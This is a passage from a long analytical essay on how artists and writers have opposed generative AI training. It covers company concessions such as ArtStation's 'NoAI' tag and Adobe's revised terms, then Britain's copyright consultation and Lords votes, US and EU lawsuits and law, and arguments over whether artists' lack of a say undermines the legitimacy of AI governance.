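ArtStation removed some of the protest images, saying they broke its terms. It declined to ban AI pictures, saying it didn't want to become a gatekeeper that stifled AI research. Within days, it offered a "NoAI" tag that members could add to their work to forbid its use in training. Many artists complained that the tag should have been on by default. The site later added a label for work made with AI and a filter to hide it, and it promised not to license members' work for training image generators.

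The 2022 protest won lasting tools for avoiding AI, but not the ban that many protesters wanted, and the argument was still going almost four years later. In September 2026, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reported further measures by the site and noted that some artists thought there was an easier solution.

### Adobe

In early June 2024, Photoshop showed users a notice asking them to accept revised terms before they could continue. The terms said that Adobe might access their content "through both automated and manual methods" and mentioned machine learning. Many users concluded that Adobe meant to train its image generator, Firefly, on unpublished client work, some of it confidential, and demanded a written promise that it would not.

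Adobe's customers could threaten to cancel their subscriptions, and rival programs such as Affinity Photo and Clip Studio Paint were cheaper. But studios exchange files in Adobe's formats, and cancelling an annual plan early could trigger a fee. The US government sued Adobe in June 2024 over how it disclosed that fee.

Adobe said the next day that it had never trained Firefly on customers' files and that it needed access for things like making thumbnails and detecting child abuse images. Within two weeks it had rewritten the terms to rule out training generative AI on customers' content. That promise is still in place, but it doesn't cover pictures that photographers and illustrators submit to Adobe Stock, the company's image library. Adobe trained Firefly on those pictures and paid the contributors a bonus, but did not let them opt out.

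Adobe gave in quickly partly because the new terms, if the company was telling the truth, only forbade something it wasn't doing. The terms were still useful to users, who can hold Adobe to a contract more easily than to a blog post. Meta could have made a similar commitment. The Norwegian publishers' first demand was that Meta's terms commit it to respecting their refusals of scraping, and Meta had already said that robots.txt would still work. By early December, Meta had not published such a commitment.

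The dispute did not visibly hurt Adobe's business. Some customers surely left, but its revenue still rose by about 11% that financial year, to $21.5 billion.

### Wizards of the Coast

Wizards of the Coast, a subsidiary of the toy company Hasbro, publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Both sell partly on their illustrations, and many players follow individual illustrators. In August 2023, fans spotted strange feet and blurred details in pictures for a *Dungeons & Dragons* book, and the illustrator admitted using AI on them. Fans wanted Wizards to keep AI out of its art.

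Wizards of the Coast's customers could stop buying its cards and books, which are luxuries, and freelance artists could refuse its commissions. The company told its illustrators not to use AI generators, and in December 2023 it extended the rule to everyone contributing to the finished *Magic* cards.

In January 2024 the company broke this promise in an advert for new cards. Fans pointed out that a pressure gauge in the picture had garbled markings, but Wizards insisted that people had made the picture. Three days later it admitted that an outside supplier had used software with AI features, and the fantasy painter Dave Rapoza announced that he would no longer work for the company. The breach would probably have gone unnoticed if fans had not examined the picture closely.

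The rule covers the games' art and does not apply to the rest of Hasbro. In September 2024 its chief executive, Chris Cocks, told investors that nearly everyone he played with used AI in some way and that the company should embrace it.

### Coca-Cola

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released AI-generated versions of its well-known Christmas advert with the red lorries. Animators and illustrators mocked them and said a company of that size could easily have paid people to make the advert. Thousands of others joined in online.

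The critics could put little pressure on Coca-Cola except by not buying its drinks. The company defended the adverts and cited tests in which ordinary viewers rated them highly. A year later it made another Christmas campaign with AI, and one of its executives said the genie was out of the bottle. The new campaign drew much the same criticism.

| Company | Trigger | Main demand | What protesters could withhold | Response | What lasted |
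|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Terms allowing it to crawl business websites | Withdraw the terms | Posts, advertising, accounts; publishers could also sue | Deleted a word, then delayed twice | Older terms remain, and new ones may return |
| ArtStation, 2022 | AI pictures on the front page | Ban or hide AI pictures; no training | Portfolios, and a usable front page | Refused a ban, added a "NoAI" tag | Tag, filter and terms against training |
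| Adobe, 2024 | Terms allowing access to users' files | Promise not to train on them | Subscriptions | Rewrote the terms within two weeks | The promise, except for Adobe Stock |
| Wizards of the Coast, 2023–24 | AI in a rulebook's art | No AI art | Purchases and commissioned work | Banned it for contributors, broke the rule once, apologised | The ban, within the games |
| Coca-Cola, 2024–25 | AI-generated Christmas advert | Pay people to make adverts | Purchases of drinks | Defended it | Another AI campaign |

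### When refusal costs a company money

Roughly, a company has a reason to give way when ignoring a protest would cost it more than the disputed policy is worth. That cost depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from the community and how many members would actually leave.

Two imaginary companies each have revenue of £100 million a year. One sells drawing software and gets 80% of its revenue from artists. The other sells soft drinks and gets 0.5% from them. If a tenth of the artists stop buying from each, the software company loses £8 million a year and the drinks company loses £50,000. If using AI would be worth £1 million a year to each company, only the software company should drop it.

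Companies that sell to artists give way fastest. The Japanese firm Celsys announced an image generator for its drawing program Clip Studio Paint on 29 November 2022 and cancelled it on 2 December, after users objected. In August 2024 the company behind the iPad drawing app Procreate promised never to put generative AI in its products, and its chief executive said in a video that he hated the technology. The company faced no particular protest at the time, but the promise was good advertising to artists and it gave up little by making it.

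It also matters whether artists have somewhere else to go. An illustrator can replace a drawing program in a day, but to leave Instagram she would have to bring her clients with her. In June 2024 many artists tried to leave together over Meta's AI training. According to The Mary Sue, they posted screenshots of their new profiles on Cara, a portfolio app, as a protest. Cara grew from about 40,000 users to more than 600,000 in a week, and its hosting company billed its founder, the photographer Jingna Zhang, nearly $100,000. Most of the newcomers' clients were still on Instagram. Some of the artists CNN interviewed in November 2026 were turning instead to Patreon and Substack, where they can earn money from existing supporters but are less likely to meet new ones.

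Artists can make up for their small numbers by winning the support of people whose business matters more to a company. In July 2026 Meta launched the image generator Muse Image and opted Instagram users in by default. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected, as did the talent agency CAA, which demanded "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness or work. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta's head of AI said the company was considering its next steps. Meta had removed the default by 11 July, according to *Meta Removes Default AI Integration On Instagram* (Kotzer, 2026). Film stars bring Instagram a large audience and attract journalists, which gives them leverage that most illustrators lack.

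These cases don't fully fit the idea of a social licence, which assumes that a company will meet damaging resistance if people don't accept what it does. Celsys did, but Coca-Cola carried on without artists' acceptance. It is more useful to say that Coca-Cola didn't need a social licence from artists than that it lacked one, because this raises the question of whose acceptance a company depends on. It also explains why illustrators can influence a drawing app much more easily than an AI developer, even though the developer trains on their pictures.

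### Protest alongside growing use

This opposition has not stopped the growth of generative AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and a year earlier it had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT. Many of these people have probably never heard of the artists' objections, and others share some of those objections but use the product anyway.

The growth shows that artists can't expect a general boycott to take users away from a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence about protests with narrower aims. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may never generate a picture, and a person can use ChatGPT for work and still want human art in a card game. Bluesky extended its Attie app even though many people blocked it, but Wizards changed its rules after complaints that were probably fewer than those blocks.

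Companies that sell AI have also learned to anticipate complaints. Axios reports that Higgsfield, an AI video company, has ten people studying the audiences of the creators it works with, and uses software to estimate how likely a campaign is to cause a backlash. This may lead to better behaviour, since someone in the company is at least asking what an audience objects to, or it may lead only to more careful advertising of the same product.

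### Why a concession may be only a delay

Meta called its November step a pause. *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company's notice doesn't mention crawling, publishers or AI training, set a deadline for the consultation or say whom Meta is consulting. Nothing in the notice would prevent Meta from bringing back the same text. *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (Manic, 2026) adds that Meta had deleted "train" from the crawling clause but kept "develop", and advises businesses not to expect the pushback to work twice.

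In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on European users' public posts, after complaints from privacy campaigners and a request from the Irish data protection regulator. It announced a restart in Britain that September. PPC Land's *Meta to use public posts to train AI models* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Meta told users it would begin training on adults' public posts and comments on 27 May unless they objected. Users in the European Union gained a delay of a little under a year and a form for objecting, but the training went ahead.

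Delay favours the company because a protest is hard to repeat. An artist who has given up a week of posting may not do it again later over a slightly reworded version of the terms, and journalists will find the second round less newsworthy. The company's lawyers, however, can keep working at no extra cost. A delay can still be useful to protesters. When Meta moved the start date of its terms to 20 November, it gave the British regulator and the courts time to act before any publisher had to accept them.

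Some apparent concessions don't do what people think they do. In 2023 Meta introduced a form for requesting the deletion of personal data that it had obtained from third parties for AI training, and many artists and journalists took it for an opt-out. *Artists and writers frustrated with lack of opt out tool*, from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces a report that there was no functional way to opt out. Useful tests of a concession are whether its wording binds the company, whether its default protects people who do nothing, and whether outsiders can notice a breach. Adobe's new terms pass the first two tests for customers' own files, but outsiders can't easily inspect its training data. Wizards' fans could notice a breach by looking at the pictures.

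### The protests that drew no coverage

All these cases are known through press coverage, and a company that backs down makes a better story than one that ignores complaints. As an invented example, suppose artists make 200 complaints to companies and 20 succeed. If the press covers 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it will report 16 successes and 18 failures. A reader would conclude that nearly half of such protests work, when the true figure is one in ten. Any large gap in coverage that favors successes would make protests look more effective than they are. Coverage also depends on a company's fame, so Coca-Cola's refusal became known, while a regional bakery that replaces its illustrator with an image generator and ignores the complaints would go unreported.

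People also can't protest against something they haven't heard about. In 2024 Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails about its plans for AI training. That summer the news site Rest of World interviewed nine Latin American artists for a report reproduced as *Who can opt-out outside the UK and the EU?* (2024). Several had not known of the plans until the European announcement in June. One of them, María Luque, looked for the objection form, but Meta had not made it available in her region. Vanclay's warning that silence does not show acceptance applies here.

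The public record also leaves out some successes. A publisher that considers AI covers, remembers what happened to Wizards and hires an illustrator instead will not announce the decision. Opposition may have its largest effect on decisions like this, in which case the public record understates its influence. Researchers could find out by asking art directors in confidence which uses of AI they had rejected and why. Without such a study, the reported cases are a reasonable guide to how companies respond once a protest becomes public, but they don't reliably show how often protests succeed.

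## How opposition reaches courts, consultations and legislatures

Judges have to rule on properly filed claims, and ministers who open a consultation have to consider the replies, whereas a company can wait for a protest to end. Few artists can reach a court or a minister alone, so campaigners and trade bodies usually turn their complaints into lawsuits or model letters, and famous supporters attract newspaper coverage. Judges and officials then respond to the parts that fit existing law or ask for changes ministers are willing to make.

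Much of these communities' complaint about AI, including their contempt for people who use it, cannot be turned into a legal claim. Copyright protects a particular picture but not the style in which someone drew it. An illustrator therefore has no copyright claim when strangers generate images in her style, though she may have one if a company copied her pictures. A fan artist is in a weaker position, because her drawing of a film character may itself infringe the studio's copyright.

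### The British consultation

The UK government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. UK law already required permission for most copying of protected work, and its exception for data mining covered only non-commercial research. Ministers offered four options and said they preferred option 3. The percentages below come from the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and cover the 10,112 people and organisations that responded through its website. The counts are approximate.

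| Option | Share of website responses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 710 |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 8,900 |
| 2. Allow data mining, with no opt-out | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3. Allow data mining, with an opt-out and more transparency | 3% | 300 |

Another 1.5% expressed no preference. About 1,400 replies came by email, and officials thought these leaned the same way. Ministers had promised that people would read every response without AI, and about 80 officials did so.

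Most respondents from the creative industries wanted compulsory licences, while most from technology companies wanted one of the two exceptions. Many replies came from individual creators and performers, so the balance between the options partly reflects which side had more people willing to write in.

### Why a consultation is not a poll

Unlike people chosen for a poll, those who answer a consultation select themselves, so the arithmetic of selection bias in surveys of artists applies here too. Suppose the country were evenly split on compulsory licences. Supporters would still supply 88% of the replies if they were about seven times as likely as everyone else to respond. A novelist worried about her income could easily be seven times as likely to fill in a long government form as an office worker who uses a chatbot and has never thought about copyright.

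Campaigning groups also affected the totals by circulating template letters and survey answers, which more than 3,000 responses followed. Removing these responses would not reverse the result. Even if all 3,000 came through the website and supported compulsory licences, about 83% of the remaining responses would still support such licences. But the totals are a poor measure of how many people each side represents, because a trade body with thousands of members and a company with a billion users each count as one response.

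Ministers don't have to follow the majority view in a consultation. Since the 1980s, English courts have required public bodies to consult while their plans are still open, to give people enough information and time to answer properly, and to consider the replies conscientiously. A reply counts for its argument and evidence. A letter that arrives 3,000 times contains only one argument, but the number of people who cared enough to send it still helps ministers judge how much trouble a decision will cause them.

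### Musicians, newspapers and the House of Lords

On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album whose track titles spelled out a demand that the government not legalise music theft. Its organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned from Stability AI over the company's use of copyrighted work. The same day, British newspapers put a joint campaign, "Make It Fair", on their front pages. In April, authors demonstrated outside Meta's London office after *The Atlantic* published a tool for searching a pirated library that Meta had used.

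Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, took the campaign into Parliament. She proposed amending the government's data-sharing bill to make AI companies disclose what they had copied. Before the vote on 12 May, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, received an open letter with more than 400 signatories (Lockheart, 2025, *House of Lords votes to require companies to reveal material*). The first vote in the table comes from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and the others come from the same official series.

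| Date in 2025 | For | Against | What the amendment would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | Made the data protection regulator report on how it enforced new duties |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | Made ministers write rules on disclosing business data used in AI models |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | Made ministers write rules on disclosing copyrighted works used in AI models |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | Required a ministerial statement on infringement, and a draft bill |

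The government lost all four votes. Its heaviest defeat was by 171 votes on 19 May (UK Parliament). The Independent's *Government suffers third defeat over copyright protection against AI* gives 287 votes in favour instead of 289 and links the result to the concerns of Elton John and Paul McCartney. John had called the government "absolute losers" over its plans. Kidron asked for less as the bill went back and forth between the two houses. On 12 May she wanted binding rules, but by 2 June she was asking for a statement and a draft bill (UK Parliament). The Guardian counted a fifth defeat soon afterwards, and a minister mentioned it in the 10 June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

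The unelected Lords can delay a bill, but by convention they eventually give way to the elected Commons, and they did so on 11 June. They had defeated the government five times without securing a disclosure rule. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* explains that the government must instead publish an economic impact assessment and a report within nine months of the bill becoming law.

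Campaigners and some journalists gave the impression that the bill would let technology companies take copyrighted work. The minister Chris Bryant denied this and told the Commons, in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, that "not a single word of copyright law" would change. He was right about the bill. But the government was still considering the opt-out exception from its consultation, which would have let companies copy work unless the owner objected, so Kidron's supporters had good reason to use the bill that was available.

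### What the British government decided

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, the UK government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It did not adopt compulsory licences either. It proposed to gather more evidence, watch foreign courts and work with companies on best practice for disclosing training data. The law therefore stayed as it was, an option that 7% of the website respondents had chosen, while far more had chosen option 1.

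Creators' opposition was only one reason ministers stopped backing the opt-out plan. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked it because they thought it was stricter than other countries' rules and so unlikely to attract AI companies to Britain. The plan was a compromise that hardly anyone wanted. Ministers also had little evidence that looser copyright would bring investment, and the UK government's accompanying assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits.

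The AI industry has a reasonable argument against compulsory licences. Large developers mostly train their models abroad, while many British companies adapt those models for particular jobs by training them further on smaller datasets. A British law on training could burden these companies without affecting the large developers. Some rightsholders replied that British copyright law should apply to models trained overseas, but ministers have not agreed.

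Large rightsholders probably influenced this outcome more than online artists did. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) credits a well-coordinated campaign by high-profile rightsholders. There is also a precedent in the 2022 consultation described in Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment*. The government of the day then proposed an exception with no opt-out and dropped it in early 2023, after music and publishing bodies objected and before most visual artists had organised. In 2025, individual creators added evidence that the objections did not come only from record companies. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, told the writers' collecting society in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026) that she was struck by the depth and breadth of creators'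 concerns, which went well beyond the famous names.

No creator has received any money as a result of the consultation. Campaigners have kept asking for disclosure. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. By late August 2026 it had 10,463 signatures, enough to oblige the government to reply but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide.

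By October, after a reorganisation of government departments, it was no longer clear who was in charge. In her letter of 13 October, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked which minister was responsible and when the government would open the consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face) that it had planned for the summer. At the start of December 2026, Britain still had the copyright law it had in December 2024. Creators had prevented a change they feared but had not obtained the one they wanted.

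### Getty Images and training abroad

Existing copyright law offers less protection than it appears to. Getty Images, a large picture library, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because, it admitted, there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). Copyright law applies country by country, so copying pictures on servers in the United States doesn't infringe copyright in Britain.

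Getty also argued that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy into Britain by offering the model there. Mrs Justice Smith rejected this in November 2025 because, in her view, the model's weights don't store any of the pictures and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty won only a narrow trademark point, since some generated images carried versions of its watermark. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes this trademark liability as one that model providers can't pass on to their users.

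In December 2025, a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was to hear the case in 2026. If Getty wins, creators could sue in Britain over models trained elsewhere, which would matter more to them than most of the options in the consultation. An individual illustrator could hardly have afforded to bring the case.

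### Artists and authors in American courts

Some visual artists have gone to court themselves. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the illustrator Kelly McKernan and the concept artist Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Their case came fairly directly out of online communities. Since September 2022 artists had been searching LAION's datasets for their own pictures with Have I Been Trained, a free tool that Holly Herndon helped create, and the plaintiffs' lawyers used those searches as evidence that the companies had copied their work.

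Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, and American creators must register a work before suing over it. Few illustrators register the pictures they post. More artists then joined, including Jingna Zhang, the founder of Cara, and their new complaint cited a list of thousands of artists' names that Midjourney's chief executive had shared on Discord. In August 2024 the judge let the central copyright claims go ahead. In late 2025, almost three years after the case began, the artists had not been paid and the two sides were still gathering evidence.

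The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the work into something different;
- the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the work.

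Two judges in San Francisco applied these factors to AI training on books in the same week of June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" and held that training on books the company had bought was fair use. He rejected the argument that competition from generated books counted against Anthropic, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

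Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but for a different reason. They had not produced evidence that a flood of generated books would harm the market for human-written ones. He thought such harm was possible, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges' disagreement about competition matters more to illustrators than the result of either case. Lost work is one of their main complaints, and it can help them in court under Chhabria's view but not under Alsup's. If courts follow Chhabria, surveys showing that illustrators have lost commissions to AI might become legal evidence. The companies' lawyers would challenge how those surveys were sampled, with some justification.

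In an earlier ruling, in February 2025, a judge rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for copying summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing research tool. That tool did not generate text, so the ruling is only a partial guide to cases about generative AI. According to the British government's report, there had been more than 70 copyright cases over AI in the United States by March 2026, and fair use remained unsettled.

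Artists benefited from a separate dispute that they did not start. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture as the work of his AI system, and the US Copyright Office refused. Mills reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026. A company that wants to own the copyright in a character design therefore still has a reason to hire a person to draw it. The British government has proposed removing the protection that British law gives to works with no human author.

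### Who received the Anthropic money

Alsup's finding on piracy exposed Anthropic to enormous damages, because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. According to Mills, the judge found that the company had stored more than seven million pirated books. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had brought the case, and Alsup allowed them to represent a class of authors and publishers. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement and Alsup gave it preliminary approval.

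The settlement covers about 480,000 works, around 7% of the number of pirated copies, and pays roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees. Many of the other files were duplicates, and others were books that nobody had registered in time with the US Copyright Office. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so a novelist with one eligible title would get about $1,500 before fees.

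Writers brought Bartz v. Anthropic, and many of them have been or will be paid under the settlement, the clearest financial success creators have had against an AI company. But Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. The settlement pays nothing to illustrators whose pictures a developer scraped from a public website, and the ruling gives them little help because Judge Alsup did not treat training itself as unlawful. The settlement also excludes self-published writers who never registered their books and fan writers who could never have sold their work.

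### Record labels and independent musicians

The three largest record companies sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies that November. The settlements included licensing deals whose terms remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money will reach performers. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) reported in July that Universal and Sony were still suing Suno.

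Those lawsuits concern recordings that the labels own, so independent musicians get nothing from them. But Suno has admitted training on publicly available songs, and Boisvert thinks independents probably made most of those. Two law firms, Delgado Entertainment Law and Hagens Berman, have been recruiting independent musicians for class actions against Suno and Udio. At least 1,300 people had joined by July. Krystle Delgado found many of them through her YouTube channel, where she told viewers that the companies "owe you money".

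Delgado's firm has a financial interest in that message, since class-action lawyers usually take a share of whatever they win. But the musicians' aim does differ from the labels'. They want the companies to reveal which recordings they used, which the labels' suits don't demand, according to Boisvert. A label with a large catalogue can safely assume that a model trained on its music, but an independent songwriter may have no way to prove that a model trained on theirs. The campaign says on its website that its members oppose the corporations that built AI systems on stolen music, rather than AI itself.

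The independents' case was still running on 7 December 2026, when Hight (2026) covered it for American public radio in *Independent artists hope lawsuit stops their music from being used*. The labels' lawsuits have so far led to licences.

### The European Union's opt-out

The European Union chose an opt-out rule in 2019, well before image generators became popular. One exception in its copyright directive allows data mining for scientific research. Another allows it for any purpose, if the person doing the mining has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right. For works online, that reservation must be machine-readable. Publishers and record companies lobbied hard over the directive, but few people in artists' communities had heard of this use of their work, so they could hardly have campaigned about it.

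The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested the rule against LAION, which had copied one of his pictures from a stock photo site while building its dataset. The site's terms forbade automated copying, but a Hamburg court rejected his claim in September 2024 because LAION had made the copy for scientific research. He lost again on appeal in December 2025, partly because the site's objection was in ordinary language, which the judges did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. An artist's objection may therefore not count as an opt-out even if any person could understand it.

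The AI Act of 2024 added two duties for companies that release general-purpose models in the European Union. They must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, companies list their main datasets and the largest 10% of the websites they scraped, measured by the amount of content. An illustrator might learn from the summary that a company had scraped ArtStation, but not whether it had her pictures, which is the information Phelan petitioned for in Britain.

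Judges haven't settled whether the 2019 exception covers generative AI. In a case brought by GEMA, the German music collecting society, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The EU's highest court has a case involving Google's Gemini, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when the chatbot's responses reproduce news articles. Both cases concern what a model puts out, and large organisations are better placed than individual artists to bring such cases.

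Dutch writers' organisations want an arrangement for the training itself. On 29 September 2026 the Dutch Association of Journalists, the Authors' Association and Lira, which collects fees for writers, protested outside Meta's office in Amsterdam. The protest launched a campaign called Opstand.ai, from the Dutch word for "uprising". The organisations demanded transparency, control and fair compensation (van der Ceelen, 2026, *Opstand.ai*). Noor van der Heijden of the Authors' Association argued that Meta had used books from illegal online libraries and so could not have had the lawful access that the exception requires. That is close to the argument that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and she expects that a court will have to decide it.

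The organisers also want a collective agreement, because a single translator can't negotiate with Meta. Lira would be an obvious candidate to collect the money, but the bargaining argument is sound. The protest supported people who write for a living and already have organisations, and van der Ceelen mentions no illustrators or fan writers. The campaign had won no payment or change in the law by the date of the protest.

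### What artists asked for and what they got

The 20 creative workers Kyi and colleagues interviewed in 2025 listed their wishes in more detail than most campaigns do. The table compares these wishes with the law as of the latest dates above.

| What interviewees wanted | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to ask before training (almost all) | Required for most copying in Britain, but not for training abroad | Not required if the use is fair | Not required unless the owner has opted out |
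| Credit (opinions differed) | No general duty for training data | No general duty for training data | Summaries name large sources, not authors |
| Payment (all 20) | Only if a company buys a licence | Settlement for pirated books; some licences | Only if a company buys a licence |
| Control after leaving an employer (many employees) | Usually none, as the employer owns the work | Usually none, as the employer owns the work | Varies by country |

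The gap between what the interviewees wanted and what the law provides matters least for credit, since not all of them wanted it. Opstand.ai's three demands are close to the old formula of consent, credit and compensation, but replace credit with transparency. Lawyers have a practical reason to prefer transparency, because a creator who can't find out whether a company used her work can't sue or ask for a fee.

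Copyright helps employed artists least. In Britain and the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff make at work, so a games studio could license a concept artist's drawings for AI training years after she left and owe her nothing. Stronger copyright would help the studio rather than the artist. She would have to rely on her employment contract or a union agreement, like the one Hollywood writers won by striking in 2023, which restricts how studios may use AI.

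The law also makes it easier for authors to get compensation than to keep their work out of AI training. In its settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept the models. Authors who wanted compensation have a claim to some, but those who never wanted a machine to learn from their work cannot undo the training by refusing the money.

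## Whether AI governance is legitimate without these communities' consent

The authors who sued Anthropic will receive money for pirated copies of their books, and the company will keep the models it trained. Money of this kind arrives after somebody else has made the decision. Many campaigners make a larger claim, that rules on AI training are illegitimate unless the people whose work trains the models have had a say in them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

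1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.
2. Decisions about how companies train and sell generative AI significantly affect artists, who supply some of the training data and compete with the results.
3. Artists have had little say in those decisions.
4. Therefore those decisions lack input legitimacy, the kind that comes from having a say.

Requiring people's consent to a decision lets them stop it, whereas people who only have a say can be overruled. Campaigners often argue for a say and then demand the power to refuse, which needs further argument.

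### Who should have a say in a decision

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Its appeal, according to *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017), is that people with a say in decisions that shape their lives can protect themselves and plan, while those without one are likely to be at the mercy of forces they barely control.

The principle that people affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to state precisely, because who is entitled to vote can depend on the result. Suppose a parliament must decide whether AI companies may copy pictures without permission. If it allows the copying, illustrators abroad lose out, so they should have had a vote. If it refuses, nothing changes for them, so they should not have had one.

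The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out this circularity in 2007, and he avoids it by including everyone whom any possible decision would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He allows that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited. His version doesn't help artists much, because an illustrator's vote on training data would count the same as that of any chatbot user or shareholder in an AI company.

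Fung's *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) offers a version that suits this dispute better. He thinks people should be able to influence an organisation if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. His principle covers companies as well as governments, which matters because a platform's terms of service often affect an artist more than a statute does. Influence can be indirect, for instance through a representative. The group entitled to it changes as the organisation's decisions affect different people, so a developer that starts copying illustrators' work should give illustrators a say from then on.

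Limiting the principle to organisations also answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. *Defining the demos* argues that a group may run its own affairs provided it doesn't injure outsiders. On this view artists need protection from harm, such as a right to sue, but not a vote. A law that paid every illustrator fairly would be acceptable even if the lawmakers had never spoken to one. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm and fair payment. The 20 creative workers whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about credit and about whether money was enough for personal projects, and an official who asked none of them would probably guess wrong. So even someone who cares only about results has a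 practical reason to accept Fung's version.

### Suppliers and competitors

The second premise combines two claims of different strength. Being harmed by competition does not by itself give people a say. A café owner has no right to vote on whether a rival opens across the street, even if it puts her out of business. If she did, hand weavers could have stopped the power loom, and every new product would need the approval of the firms it threatened.

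Supplying data is a better ground for claiming a say in AI governance. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists it among four reasons why the public should take part in decisions about AI. But this reason also applies to people who aren't artists. LAION-5B contains billions of pictures from all over the web, including shop photographs and family snapshots, so anyone who has posted a picture online may have supplied data.

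Many artists have supplied training data for AI models and also face competition from them, and the combination strengthens their claim to a say in AI governance. Their case resembles that of a café owner whose new rival copied her menu. This comparison applies fully to illustrators and commercial translators. A fan writer who gives stories away has supplied data but has no sales to lose, so her claim depends on control over her own work. A painter who sells canvases may have supplied as much data as an illustrator but lost little income. The strength of the claim therefore varies within creative communities.

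### How much say artists have had

Artists had no say in the early datasets. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describes participation as three steps that must happen in order. People need to know what is happening, then be able to agree or refuse, and then be able to shape the result. Before late 2022, most artists whose work was in the training data did not know it was being used, so they had not reached the first step.

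The premise is less clearly true of the law. Artists vote in elections, an elected European Parliament approved the 2019 exception for data mining, and thousands of creators answered the British consultation. But politicians learn almost nothing from a general election about voters' views on training data, and a Polish illustrator has no vote in the United States, where many large developers are based. At work, some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed felt left out of discussions about AI and found it hard to explain their concerns to those who build it. Very few belonged to a union.

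Artists might still influence decisions through public debate. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein tested how well that debate reflects artists' views, most recently in a version of their study from July 2026. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran 17 Google searches, such as "AI art impact on artists", and collected 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, court filings and research papers. They cut these into 1,736 chunks of about 250 words.
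2. Software turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings had similar numbers, much as neighbouring towns have similar map coordinates.
3. An algorithm sorted the chunks into 20 topics, which two people and four AI models then labelled.
4. The researchers took the answers of the 252 American artists in Lovato's survey, rewrote them as 1,259 short statements expressing 70 distinct positions, and placed these on the same map.

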